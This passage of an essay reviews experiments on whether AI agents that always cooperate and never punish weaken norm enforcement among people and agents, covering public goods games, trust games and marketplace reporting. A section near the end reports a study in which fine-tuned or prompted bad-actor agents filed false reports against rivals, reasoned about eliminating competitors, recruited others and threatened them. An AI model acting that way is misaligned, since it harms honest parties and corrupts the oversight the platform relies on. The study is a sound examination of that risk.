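| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 0.9 |

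The last column follows from the payoffs. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, so average earnings fall by four tokens for each punishment per agent.

Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o almost always joined the group that could punish, but they rewarded far more often than they punished. Three of the reasoning models free-rode heavily, although o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini had only one run each. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

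The ratios also make some of the models look more alike than they were. GPT-4o agents punished about once every 25 rounds. Llama agents punished about once a round, which looks rare in the ratio only because they also gave about 18 rewards, nearly their whole budget. A free rider gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20 tokens, but loses 18 tokens if each of the six others punishes it once. Llama agents therefore punished often enough that they could have deterred a lone free rider by aiming every punishment at it.

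The Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o agents never had to punish a free rider, because none of them gave 5 tokens or fewer. When everyone in a group cooperates, neither a low rate of punishment nor a high rate of cooperation shows whether a model leaves enforcement to others. To find out, an experimenter has to put a free rider in the model's group.

Llama's contributions don't seem to have depended on the threat of punishment either. Llama agents gave 18.8 tokens when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reduced the punished agent's loss from 3 tokens to 1, and 18.5 when they tripled the tokens an agent had to spend to punish. They ran each variation only once.

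GPT-4o sorted the agents' explanations of their decisions into categories. Avoiding retaliation or punishment came up in the explanations for 31% of the more cooperative models' sanctioning decisions. Yet the agents' labels changed every round, so no agent could have identified a punisher in later rounds.

### Fines that do not deter

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared human data with Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens per round, with and without a stage in which players could spend 1 token to take 3 away from someone else. The table gives contributions in the last round. Its last column gives the change in punishment received for each extra token a player contributed, which is positive if high contributors were punished more.

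| Player | Without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |
| **Qwen 2.5 0.5B** | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| **Qwen 2.5 1.5B** | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| **Qwen 2.5 3B** | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| **Qwen 2.5 14B** | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered the agents' at every size. Part of the difference is that the agents had less to correct, since people's contributions collapse without punishment while the agents' stayed level or rose. But even the models that contributed most could have given more, and punishing the most generous player gives nobody a reason to contribute more.

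Among people, punishment of high contributors is often revenge, as in the experiments by Cinyabuguma and colleagues. The Qwen models showed no sign of revenge. The amount of punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to the amount it gave in the next round, and the 1.5B and 14B models already punished high contributors in round one, when there was nothing to avenge. Renaming the punishment a "deduction" or a "fee" made no consistent difference. Teo warns that the targeting pattern is unstable, and that the program counted unreadable answers as zero, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

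Newer models punish a great deal. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), nine of the eleven models paid to punish, typically in 97% of runs and spending 2.5 points per agent per round. Final contributions nevertheless fell in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible, in one case by more than half the endowment. The models that spent most on punishment saw the largest falls. Punishment could have reduced contributions, or agents could have punished more because other copies of the same model stopped contributing. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

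These results undermine premise 3 as a general claim about AI agents, but the agents' fines don't help enforcement much, because fining the wrong people is arguably worse for a norm than fining nobody.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports a market experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one good and bartered for two others. An agent could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. The prompt told each agent to care only about its own total. After round 50, hard-coded defectors joined in three waves, until they made up 47% of the market. In one of eight versions, agents could anonymously spend 1 unit to take 3 from anyone.

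Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned 1,209 units on average when they could only talk to each other, and 685 when they could also punish, the worst result of the eight. Second-order free riding, which Ng and Shen blame, can't be the whole explanation. If nobody punished, the market should do about as well as one without punishment, yet honest agents earned 41% less with punishment in the first 50 rounds, before any hard-coded defector had arrived. They may have fined each other over minor disputes, or traded less for fear of fines. The gap may also have been chance, because each version ran only once.

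### When models play people

The clearest evidence that models can punish effectively comes from simulations in which they play human characters. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Luna, the age, education and personality scores of people who had answered a survey. The models then acted out 30 classic experiments, including a public goods game with four players and five rounds, with or without punishment.

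Average contributions were 7 percentage points higher with punishment than without it in the first round, and about 35 points higher in the last. Punishment increased contributions for all eight models. In one run without punishment, contributions fell from 46% of the endowment to zero. In the matching run with punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, even though the players stopped punishing after the initial fines.

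These characters free-rode when they could do so unpunished, as people do, so there was free-riding for a fine to correct. Contributions from the Qwen agents and most of the models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* didn't decline the way people's do.

Recognising a famous experiment and acting out its result may explain some of the models' behaviour, but not all of it, because in many of the other tasks they predicted the human result correctly and then failed to reproduce it. One of those tasks, from the same human experiment as the game used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, compares players who choose their group with players assigned to one. In that task, the models matched the human result in 45% of runs and reversed it in 53%.

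Zheng and colleagues show that current models can play a punisher when the role calls for one. That finding doesn't cover how they punish under ordinary instructions, such as a purchasing agent's, which don't include a stranger's personality scores. Even rewording the general role instruction noticeably changed the best model's score across the 30 tasks.

### Rules, generations and a shared lake

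Agents that can write their own rules seem to avoid requiring each other to punish. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let six copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B propose rules and vote on them every ten rounds. In 30 runs, the agents never proposed a rule requiring members to pay to punish one another. Their rules set minimum contributions, appealed to fairness, and in one example imposed a 5% penalty for giving too little.

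Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members, but a 5% penalty is a sanction. The agents avoided making individual members pay to impose it, and a group could have good reasons for that, as the earlier comparison of individual fines with punishment funds suggests. Only ten of the 30 runs were public goods games. The others were a trading game and a grid world, where the agents could attack and steal but had no ordinary system of fines.

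For comparison, Niranjani and colleagues used an automated search to find rules to impose on the agents. In the public goods game, these rules told agents to contribute all 10 tokens and spend 1 token punishing anyone who gave less. Groups under the imposed rules scored 0.47 on a scale that combined output, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 under the agents' own rules. When the experimenters changed the pot so that it shrank contributions by a quarter, all the agents still followed their fixed instructions to contribute and punish, and so enforced a norm that had become harmful. Their groups scored 0.48, lower than groups with the agents' own rules (0.54) or no rules (0.51).

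Selection among agents might also favour those that leave punishment to others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a donor game for ten generations. Each agent started with 10 units, and recipients received twice what donors gave up. No pair met twice, but donors could see how recipients had treated others. The richest half survived each generation, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

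Paying to punish therefore lowered an agent's own chance of surviving. Even so, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, which were already the most cooperative, earned more when they could pay to punish, but groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o agents did not. The Claude agents' strategies also became more complex over the generations, and some took into account how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved. All three models are also old, and outcomes varied between runs of the same model, apparently depending on the strategies the first generation happened to write.

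Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a lake whose fish grow back unless the group takes too many. Agents chose how hard to fish, could pay to punish someone, saw how others were doing and voted on a shared norm. In a test with agents that followed simple programmed rules rather than language models, the stock collapsed faster when they switched punishment off at step 15.

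In tests with language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B), Gupta and colleagues removed social learning and voting rather than punishment. Groups lasted an average of 16 rounds with neither and 27 with voting alone. The tests therefore show that a shared norm helps language models preserve a resource, but not how much of the benefit depends on punishment.

### Can rewards replace fines?

If cooperative agents prefer rewards, the obvious reply to premise 3 is that they enforce norms through rewards instead of fines. A reward can deter free riding as effectively as a fine, provided free riders don't get it.

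The costs fall at different times. In the seven-player game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, a free rider saves 15.4 tokens. The others can cancel that advantage with six punishments, or by making sure each contributor receives 16 more reward tokens than a free rider does. Suppose the contributors share the cost equally:

| Free riders among seven players | Punishments needed | Each contributor spends | Reward tokens needed | Each contributor spends |
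|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 112 | 16 |
| **1** | 6 | 1 | 96 | 16 |
| **3** | 18 | 4.5 | 64 | 16 |
| **5** | 30 | 15 | 32 | 16 |

When everybody complies, fines cost nothing, but rewards cost the group the most because everyone has earned one. Fines cost a lot when few comply.

Contributors get the 16 tokens back from each other, whereas deterring one free rider with six fines destroys 24 tokens a round. Rewards therefore seem better for the group as a whole.

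Rewards are much harder for an individual to sustain. When everybody contributes, a player who gives no rewards still collects 16 tokens and finishes nearly 19 ahead of each of the others, who spend 16 and get back only about 13. This puts willingness to reward under constant pressure, whereas willingness to punish only drifts when nobody needs punishing. An advantage of rewards is that everyone can see in every round who isn't giving them, and the others can respond by withholding theirs, which saves money. That requires players to recognise each other from one round to the next.

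Zheng and colleagues also tested rewards, which raised contributions in 73% of runs and lowered them in 25%. Punishment raised contributions in 90% of runs and never lowered them. The comparison is rough because the reward game had eight players and eight rounds.

An agent that rewards contributors can still let people spend less on punishment. Suppose a group consists of three people who punish, three AI agents that contribute and never punish, and one person tempted to free-ride. If the agents only contribute, the three punishers must each spend 2 tokens to deter the free rider. If each agent also gives 3 reward tokens to every contributor, about as many as the Llama agents gave, the free rider misses out on 9 tokens, and each punisher needs to spend only 1.

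Rewards discourage free riding only if the agents check who contributed. An agent that rewards everyone leaves the free rider's advantage unchanged. The punishment-to-reward ratios don't show whether the Llama agents rewarded selectively, because they don't identify who received the rewards. In the market with the padded bills, the purchasing agent wasn't reading the delivery records, and it would have to read them to pay bonuses only to honest suppliers.

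Institutions can also hinder peers who enforce a norm. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models defectors, cooperators who reward others, and cooperators who punish. Of the policies that used penalties, only penalising defectors was effective. Penalising the rewarders or punishers removed both cooperators and the pressure on defectors. A marketplace that banned traders from penalising each other, without penalising cheats itself, would risk the same result.

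### Groups with fewer punishers

Few studies vary the share of agents that don't punish and measure what the remaining punishers do. Most of the experiments above fill a group with copies of one model, so nobody can observe how a punisher adjusts to a partner that never punishes. Ng and Shen varied the number of defectors instead. Gupta and colleagues mixed agents that began with altruistic and selfish beliefs, but measured how long the fish lasted, not who made sacrifices to protect them. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a game with sanctions, but only as one of several tests for predicting how well models work in teams.

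A direct test would be simple to run. Keep one scripted free rider in a group of seven, replace the punishers one at a time with agents that contribute and never sanction, and count what each remaining punisher spends. At the prices used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, deterrence requires:

| Punishers left | Each must spend | Free rider loses if each still spends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **6** | 1 | 18 |
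| **3** | 2 | 9 |
| **2** | 3 | 6 |
| **1** | 6 | 3 |

Free riding saves 15.4 tokens, so five punishers are already too few to deter it if each still spends only 1. Deterrence survives if the remaining punishers make up the difference, but each must spend more as their number falls. They might instead spend less than before, for instance because they see others contributing without punishing and decide that punishment isn't expected of them. The argument about AI agents predicts that they will spend less, and the experiment would need human punishers to test this properly.

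## How people respond to partners who always cooperate

People can exploit a partner that always cooperates, imitate it or ignore it. If premise 4 is right, they will exploit it by defecting, because defection has become more profitable. If people ignore the agents, the agents dilute enforcement but cause no further decay. Imitation could help or harm, because people could copy the agents' constant contributions, their failure to punish, or both.

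### Exploitation

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played a game once, with either another person or an AI. In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or leave the decision to the second player. The second player then either gives each of them 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. When the first player left the decision to them, 75% of second players in the United States shared with a person but only 34% shared with an AI.

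People exploited the AI when they gained by it. Among second players, 79% had expected a person to trust them and 83% had expected an AI to, so low expectations of the AI do not explain the gap. In the Stag Hunt, where defecting on a cooperator lowers the defector's own score, 80% cooperated with an AI and 86% with a person. That difference is not statistically significant, so people did not simply want to beat the machine.

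The response is not universal, however. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Trusting the second player pays only if more than 43% of second players share:

| Second players | Partner who trusted them | Shared | First player's average points from trusting | Points from ending the game |
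|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | person | 75% | 53 | 30 |
| | AI | 34% | 24 | 30 |
| **Japan** | person | 66% | 46 | 30 |
| | AI | 56% | 39 | 30 |

An AI that always trusted its partner would therefore lose from this in the American sample and gain in the Japanese one. The remaining gap of 10 percentage points in Japan was not statistically significant, although a sample of this size could miss a modest difference. People who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6.

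The AI partners in these games cooperated as often as people had in the same role, so they were not unconditional cooperators (ALLC). Ophelia Deroy, the 2021 study's senior author, predicted in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people would exploit a robot they knew would cooperate "no matter what". The Trust game comes close to testing this, because the second player chooses after learning that the partner has cooperated, and the two never meet again.

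Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, used AI partners much closer to unconditional cooperators (ALLC). They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner in each round. Some students played other people, and the rest played GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. The "cooperative" agents cooperated almost every time and kept their promises. The "fair" agents gave some weight to the common good but slightly more to their own interest, and sometimes defected after promising to cooperate.

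When students knew what kind of partner they had, they cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents than with people. They cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with people, and broke fewer promises to them than to the cooperative agents. Students who had played with cooperative agents disagreed sharply about how much other students would cooperate with such partners, while those who had played with fair agents expected a lot of cooperation. The agents' steady cooperation does not seem to have established a norm of returning it.

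People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke a promise. But this finding pools all three personas, so other differences between the agents may explain it. Fear of retaliation is an unlikely explanation, because students knew they would have a new partner in the next round.

People can cooperate with bots about as often as with humans and still exploit them more. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), 402 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as humans or bots and predicted what each partner would do. They cooperated 52% of the time with humans and 49% with bots, which was not a statistically significant difference. In about 14% of choices with humans and 21% with bots, they expected the partner to cooperate and defected anyway. In about 34% and 30% respectively, they defected because they expected the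 partner to defect. People exploited the bots more but also trusted them slightly more, and the effects on the overall cooperation rate partly cancelled out.

People also cooperated more with partners labelled female than with those labelled male. The cooperation rates were 55% and 40% for bots, and 62% and 39% for humans. But when people defected, exploitation was more often the motive against female-labelled bots than against any other group.

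People may treat an AI agent better when its earnings go to a person than when they go to no one. In an experiment with 1,198 people, reported in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that participants showed much more concern for a machine partner, and more reciprocity, when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. This may not hold when the earnings go to an institution. In a replication of the Trust game by Karpus and colleagues, people still exploited an AI that earned money for the institution it represented. A supplier may therefore be more hesitant to overcharge a sole trader's AI agent than a large company's.

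Customers in Anthropic's 2025 shop trial also took advantage of a generous AI by talking Claude into discounts. This is only an anecdote, because the trial had no human shopkeeper for comparison, and the customers might have haggled just as hard with a generous person.

All of this evidence concerns how people treat the AI, not how they then treat one another.

### Imitation

The best case for imitation comes from experiments in which people play with other people. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. When everyone knows which round is the last, defecting in that round carries no penalty. Players who expect a defection in round ten have a reason to defect in round nine, and so on back to the start. The first defection did come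 earlier over the first several days, but this unravelling stopped after about a week. About 40% of players were "resilient cooperators", who did not start defecting earlier even when this cost them a lot.

Mao and colleagues used a learning model to predict that a large enough minority of such players could stop the unravelling permanently. The donation game shows how this could work, and why ALLC players could not do the same. Suppose most players cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the tenth, and retaliate if their partner defects earlier. A player who is considering defecting one round earlier than they do would earn the following, with b = 3 and c = 1:

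| Partner | Defect from round 10 | Defect from round 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Never defects first, but retaliates** | 21 | 19 |
| **Unconditional cooperator (ALLC)** | 21 | 22 |
| **Defects in round 10, and retaliates** | 18 | 19 |

Defecting a round earlier loses 2 against a partner who retaliates but never defects first, and gains 1 against either of the other two types. Once more than a third of players are retaliators of this kind, waiting until round ten to defect is the better choice and the unravelling stops. Players who always cooperate (ALLC) cannot stop it, however many there are, because defecting a round earlier always gains 1 against them.

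A player can be resilient in this sense and still retaliate, so the experiment is evidence for never defecting first, which Axelrod called being "nice", but not for ignoring defections. The same caution applies to the language models that Jung and colleagues instructed to be resilient cooperators.

*Suckers or Saviors?* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) provides more direct evidence that people who always cooperate can set an example. When a group included someone who contributed every time, whatever the others did, the other members contributed more, apparently because they took the steady contributions as a sign of what the group considered normal. An AI agent might have the same influence if people see it as a member of the group. But people may regard its contributions as something its developer programmed, and so as weak evidence of what people expect of one another.

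### No detectable effect

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one scripted bot play ten rounds of a public goods game, with 100 tokens each per round. The pot grew by half before the four shared it, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every member. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The researchers told half the groups that the bot was an AI and the other half that it was a person.

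The 236 participants in the final sample gave about 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end. Neither the bot's strategy nor the label made a significant difference. People with a free-riding bot gave an estimated 1.1 tokens more than those with an unconditionally cooperative bot, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 fewer to 6.7 more. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards, people cooperated about equally often whichever bot they had played with.

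This result doesn't rule out some imitation. The comparison between bots controls for what the other members gave in the previous round. If that figure includes the bot's contribution, as the total on participants' screens did, the comparison leaves out the bot's most direct influence on people. Participants gave 0.14 tokens more for each additional token the others had given. If the 0.14 figure applies to the average of the other three members, a bot that gives 100 tokens instead of nothing would raise each person's next contribution by about 5 tokens.

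Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had contributed, and they had no means of punishing anyone. The experiment therefore tests whether people comply with a norm alongside a bot, not whether they enforce it, a distinction Mutzner and colleagues also make. Premise 4 could still hold for punishment even if it fails for contributions.

People may contribute less beside a cooperative agent because they see that the group no longer needs their contribution, as in the model by Terrucha and colleagues. They are not necessarily exploiting the agent.

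### Sanctions against supposed machines

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, let people sanction one another. They had 1,988 people play 20 rounds in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the pot was multiplied by 1.6. All the players were human, but in some groups each participant believed the other three were machines. This separates the effect of believing one's partners are machines from the effect of how machines behave.

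Where sanctions were available, players saw each person's contribution and could pay 4 tokens to give someone 12 or take 12 away. A player gained 12 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20, so one punishment cancelled the gain. The second column below gives the 95% confidence interval for how much less people contributed when they believed their partners were machines. The remaining columns show how often players used each opportunity to sanction.

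| Available sanctions | Shortfall with supposed machines, in tokens | Rewards: people / supposed machines | Punishments: people / supposed machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None, only totals visible** | 2.4 to 4.0 | – | – |
| **None, individual contributions visible** | 1.5 to 5.8 | – | – |
| **Rewards** | 2.2 to 5.9 | 73% / 47% | – |
| **Punishments** | 1.0 to 4.2 | – | 2% / 4% |
| **Both** | −1.5 to 2.3 | 46% / 31% | 3% / 4% |

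Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but only the combination closed the gap between people who believed their partners were machines and people who believed they were human. Makovi and colleagues suggest that people rewarded by supposed machines tended to test whether they could get away with giving less, and that the possibility of punishment discouraged this. They found this pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs a separate test.

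The last column matters most for enforcement. People punished the supposed machines slightly more often than they punished people, perhaps because contributions were lower in those groups. In *Playing Against the Machine*, by contrast, people facing an AI mostly gave up the threat of retaliation. That AI behaved well, whereas the supposed machines were people who sometimes free-rode, so people may stop punishing machines only when the machines behave well.

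The low rates also show that the threat of punishment can work even when people rarely punish. Contributions rose although players who believed their partners were human punished only about five times per group in 20 rounds. If agents that never punish replaced half of those players, there might be only two or three fewer punishments per group, but free riders would face fewer people who might punish them.

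The supposed machines were actually people who punished and rewarded, so the experiment cannot show how people react to machines that never do either. Some groups without sanctions were told that only one or two of the other players were machines, and they contributed as much as groups who believed everyone was human. Makovi and colleagues did not test such mixed groups with punishment.

### Punishing because others punish

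People may also consider what others do when deciding whether to punish, so agents could affect enforcement even if no one exploits them. Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020) tested this in *Conditional punishment* with 999 people and no AI. Pairs played a single Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting gained a player 7 points whatever the partner did. Each player could then spend up to 10 points to punish a partner who had defected, and each point spent took 3 from the defector.

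Before deciding, players considered a reference group of 50 people who had played earlier and whose choices did not affect their own payoff. About half the participants said how much they would punish at each possible level of cooperation in that group, and the others did so for each possible level of punishment. Many punishers applied the same penalty throughout, but two other reactions were common:

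- "Norm enforcers" punished more when cooperation was common. They spent 1.6 points on average when almost nobody in the reference group cooperated and 6.3 when almost everyone did.
- "Conformist punishers" punished more when others did. They spent 0.8 points when the reference group spent nothing and 6.5 when it spent 10.

An agent that always cooperates and never punishes would push these two groups in opposite directions. In the pool from which Li and colleagues drew the reference groups, 69% cooperated and people spent an average of 2.7 points on punishing a defector. Suppose AI agents join such a population and make up a fifth of it:

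| | People only | One fifth AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation rate** | 69% | 75% |
| **Average points spent on punishing a defector** | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| **Defector's expected loss (defecting gains 7)** | 8.1 | 6.5 |

Dilution alone would make defection profitable here once agents exceeded about 14% of the population. If people's reactions are roughly linear between the extremes, the higher cooperation rate would lead each norm enforcer to spend about 0.3 points more, and the lower punishment rate would lead each conformist to spend about 0.3 points less. These reactions nearly cancel out if both types are equally common.

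The two effects no longer cancel out when almost everyone already cooperates. If the cooperation rate is 95% before the agents arrive, it can hardly rise, so norm enforcers have almost no reason to punish more. Conformists still see less punishment and reduce their own, which lowers the average that other conformists see. Agents that never punish could therefore weaken enforcement most in populations where cooperation is already high.

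Li and colleagues also modeled how these types interact. In their model, people cooperate if they expect more than half of the population to punish defectors. In the long run, the population cooperates if the share of people who always punish, plus half the combined share of norm enforcers and conformists, exceeds 50%. Conformists help cooperation start but can also make it collapse suddenly, while norm enforcers keep it stable once it is common.

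If 30% always punish, 25% are norm enforcers, 25% are conformists and the rest never punish, the total is 55%, so cooperation lasts. If newcomers who never punish made up more than 9% of the population, the total would fall below 50% and defection would prevail. But the model's non-punishers defect when they expect little punishment. Agents that always cooperate would encourage the norm enforcers, so cooperation might last even if these agents made up more than 9% of the population.

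These calculations assume that people count AI agents when they judge what is normal. The experiment used human reference groups, so it cannot confirm this. If people consider only other humans, the agents would still weaken deterrence through dilution but would not change anyone's willingness to punish.

### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments both varies the share of non-punishing AI agents in a group and measures how much its human members spend on punishing one another. Mutzner and colleagues propose varying the proportion of AI agents and showing individual contributions, and Makovi and colleagues leave gradual changes in group composition to later work. Their designs already contain most of what such an experiment needs. For example, *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* describes a game in which either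 a bot or a human can be the punisher.

The most informative experiment would compare two kinds of agents that contribute equally, only one of which punishes free riders. If people punish less alongside the agents that never punish, the agents' contributions cannot explain the difference. As in the test suggested for language models, every group would also need a scripted free rider.

Afterwards, the participants should play in groups made up only of people. If they start punishing free riders again at once, they had only adjusted to the agents. If they still leave free riders unpunished, the agents have weakened enforcement even in groups without agents.

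## What agents could do instead, and what it costs

A company that doesn't want its agent to pay every claim has four broad options. The agent can reciprocate with some forgiveness, refuse partners with a bad reputation, report violations and leave the sanction to an institution, or punish violators itself. In the market with the padded bills, 70 of the 100 original buyers check. If all 25 purchasing agents adopted the same option, the three measures of enforcement would come out like this:

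| What the 25 agents do | Padded bills that meet a sanction | Expected loss per padded bill | Checkers needed among the other 100 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay every claim** | 56% | 11.2 | 75 |
| **Check, but overlook one false claim in five** | 72% | 14.4 | 55 |
| **Refuse suppliers whom others have caught** | 56% | 13.4 | 70 |
| **Report false claims to the operator, who acts on half** | 66% | 13.2 | 63 |
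| **Check, and pay 10 to fine the supplier another 30** | 76% | 21.2 | 35 |

A supplier caught by a checker loses the surcharge and an order worth 20, as before, and the operator imposes the same loss. Agents that go by reputation don't check bills, but they turn away a supplier that someone else has caught. The chance that the supplier's next customer is one of these agents is one in five.

With 70 checkers, all four options make padding unprofitable again, though refusal only barely does. Direct punishment does best on every measure, but the table leaves out misread bills, false accusations and what the agents' owners pay.

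### Forgiving a misread move

Reciprocity requires the least information, because an agent only has to know how its partner has treated it. The agent's owner bears the burden of checking and loses any deals the agent breaks off. The main danger is that the agent misreads its partner's behavior.

Suppose two strict tit-for-tat agents start by cooperating, and each misreads 5% of the other's moves. If one mistakes cooperation for defection, the effect is the same as an accidental defection. The two agents start taking turns defecting, and the next misreading is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation.

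The chance that either agent cooperates in round t is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^(t − 1)

which is 100% in the first round, 69% in the tenth and 57% in the twentieth. With b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds on average, each agent earns 15.3 per match instead of 20. Overlooking some apparent defections recovers most of the loss:

| Defections overlooked | Cooperation in round 10 | Two such agents earn | A steady defector earns against one |
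|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 69% | 15.3 | 4.4 |
| **One in five** | 86% | 18.0 | 9.5 |
| **One in three** | 92% | 18.7 | 12.9 |
| **One in two** | 95% | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| **Three in four** | 98% | 19.7 | 23.6 |

Misreading also helps defectors because some of their defections are mistaken for cooperation, which lowers the leniency limit from 63% to 59%. Agents that overlook a third of defections stay well below that limit, but defection becomes advantageous in a market full of agents that overlook three quarters.

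### Refusing partners with a bad reputation

A discriminating agent needs a record of how its partner has treated others, and observers need a rule that excuses justified refusals. Its owner loses the deals it turns down. In the bill market, the agent also depends on buyers who check. If those buyers stopped checking, every supplier would have a clean record and the agents would refuse nobody.

A few discriminating agents sharply raised cooperation in Pires and Santos's models, but real language models seem to find reputations hard to use. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas. The paper then compared ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. Under mediation, agents can delegate their decision to a third party, which chooses based on who else has delegated. Under contracts, agents agree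 on payments that depend on each agent's actions.

The scores given by Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, run from 0, where everyone defects, to 1 for the cooperative outcome. The last column applies after models that earn more have displaced those that earn less:

| Arrangement | Six models in equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repeated meetings** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
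| **Reputation: the partner's recent record** | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation: also the records of its past partners** | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

More information made the reputation systems worse. This is a problem for the theory, because rules such as stern judging require information about whether someone who was refused cooperation deserved it. Tewolde suggests that a contract states how the incentives have changed, whereas with reputation an agent has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. These agents also could not agree on a norm for judging the histories. A marketplace might do better to publish one verdict on each trader than to give every agent the raw record.

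### Reporting, and who abuses it

An agent can report violations without refusing to cooperate or fining anyone, but it needs evidence that someone else can check. For example, a purchasing agent could still pay a suspicious surcharge and send the delivery record to the operator. The institution pays for investigations, which a compulsory punishment fund could cover. The obvious weakness is that reports may be false.

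In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested how serious this is in three simulated environments. In the first, marketing agents posted promotions and competed for users' votes. In the second, pairs of chatbot services answered the same request and users picked the better answer. In the third, agents fished a shared lake whose stock could collapse. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds and had rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards. Agents could report one another, and any agent the platform removed earned nothing afterward.

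Half the agents were bad actors. Some were copies of Qwen3-Next-80B that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. Others were prompted to win by any means and, in some versions, to misuse the reporting system.

At first the platform removed anyone who was reported. The bad agents, which had been fine-tuned, broke the rules more often than the good agents. In the marketing and chatbot environments they also filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In those two environments the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Only the bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate rivals, and in rare cases they tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened competitors.

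In the fishing environment, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly accurately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives, because a marketing agent benefits from removing any rival, honest or not, while a fishing agent gains most from removing those who overfish. Agents prompted to win at all costs didn't make this distinction, and their false reports emptied the fishery within three rounds.

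Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. In the simplest, a small language model checked each report before the platform removed anyone. A harsher version also removed reporters whose reports failed the check. The other two gave each reporter a reliability score, starting at two thirds, and ran a check only when the combined scores behind the reports against an agent were high enough. With v confirmed reports and f false ones, the basic score is

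(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

An agent can keep this score fairly high by mixing true reports with false ones. The final version replaces f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), so each false report counts more than the one before. With k = 3, an agent with five confirmed and five false reports scores 0.13 instead of 0.54. An agent with five confirmed reports and one honest mistake still scores 0.64.

The next table shows how well each version separated bad agents from good ones, where a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns cover the fine-tuned bad actors, and the last gives the worst result across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad actor.

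| What the platform does | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Removes anyone reported** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| **Checks reports first** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
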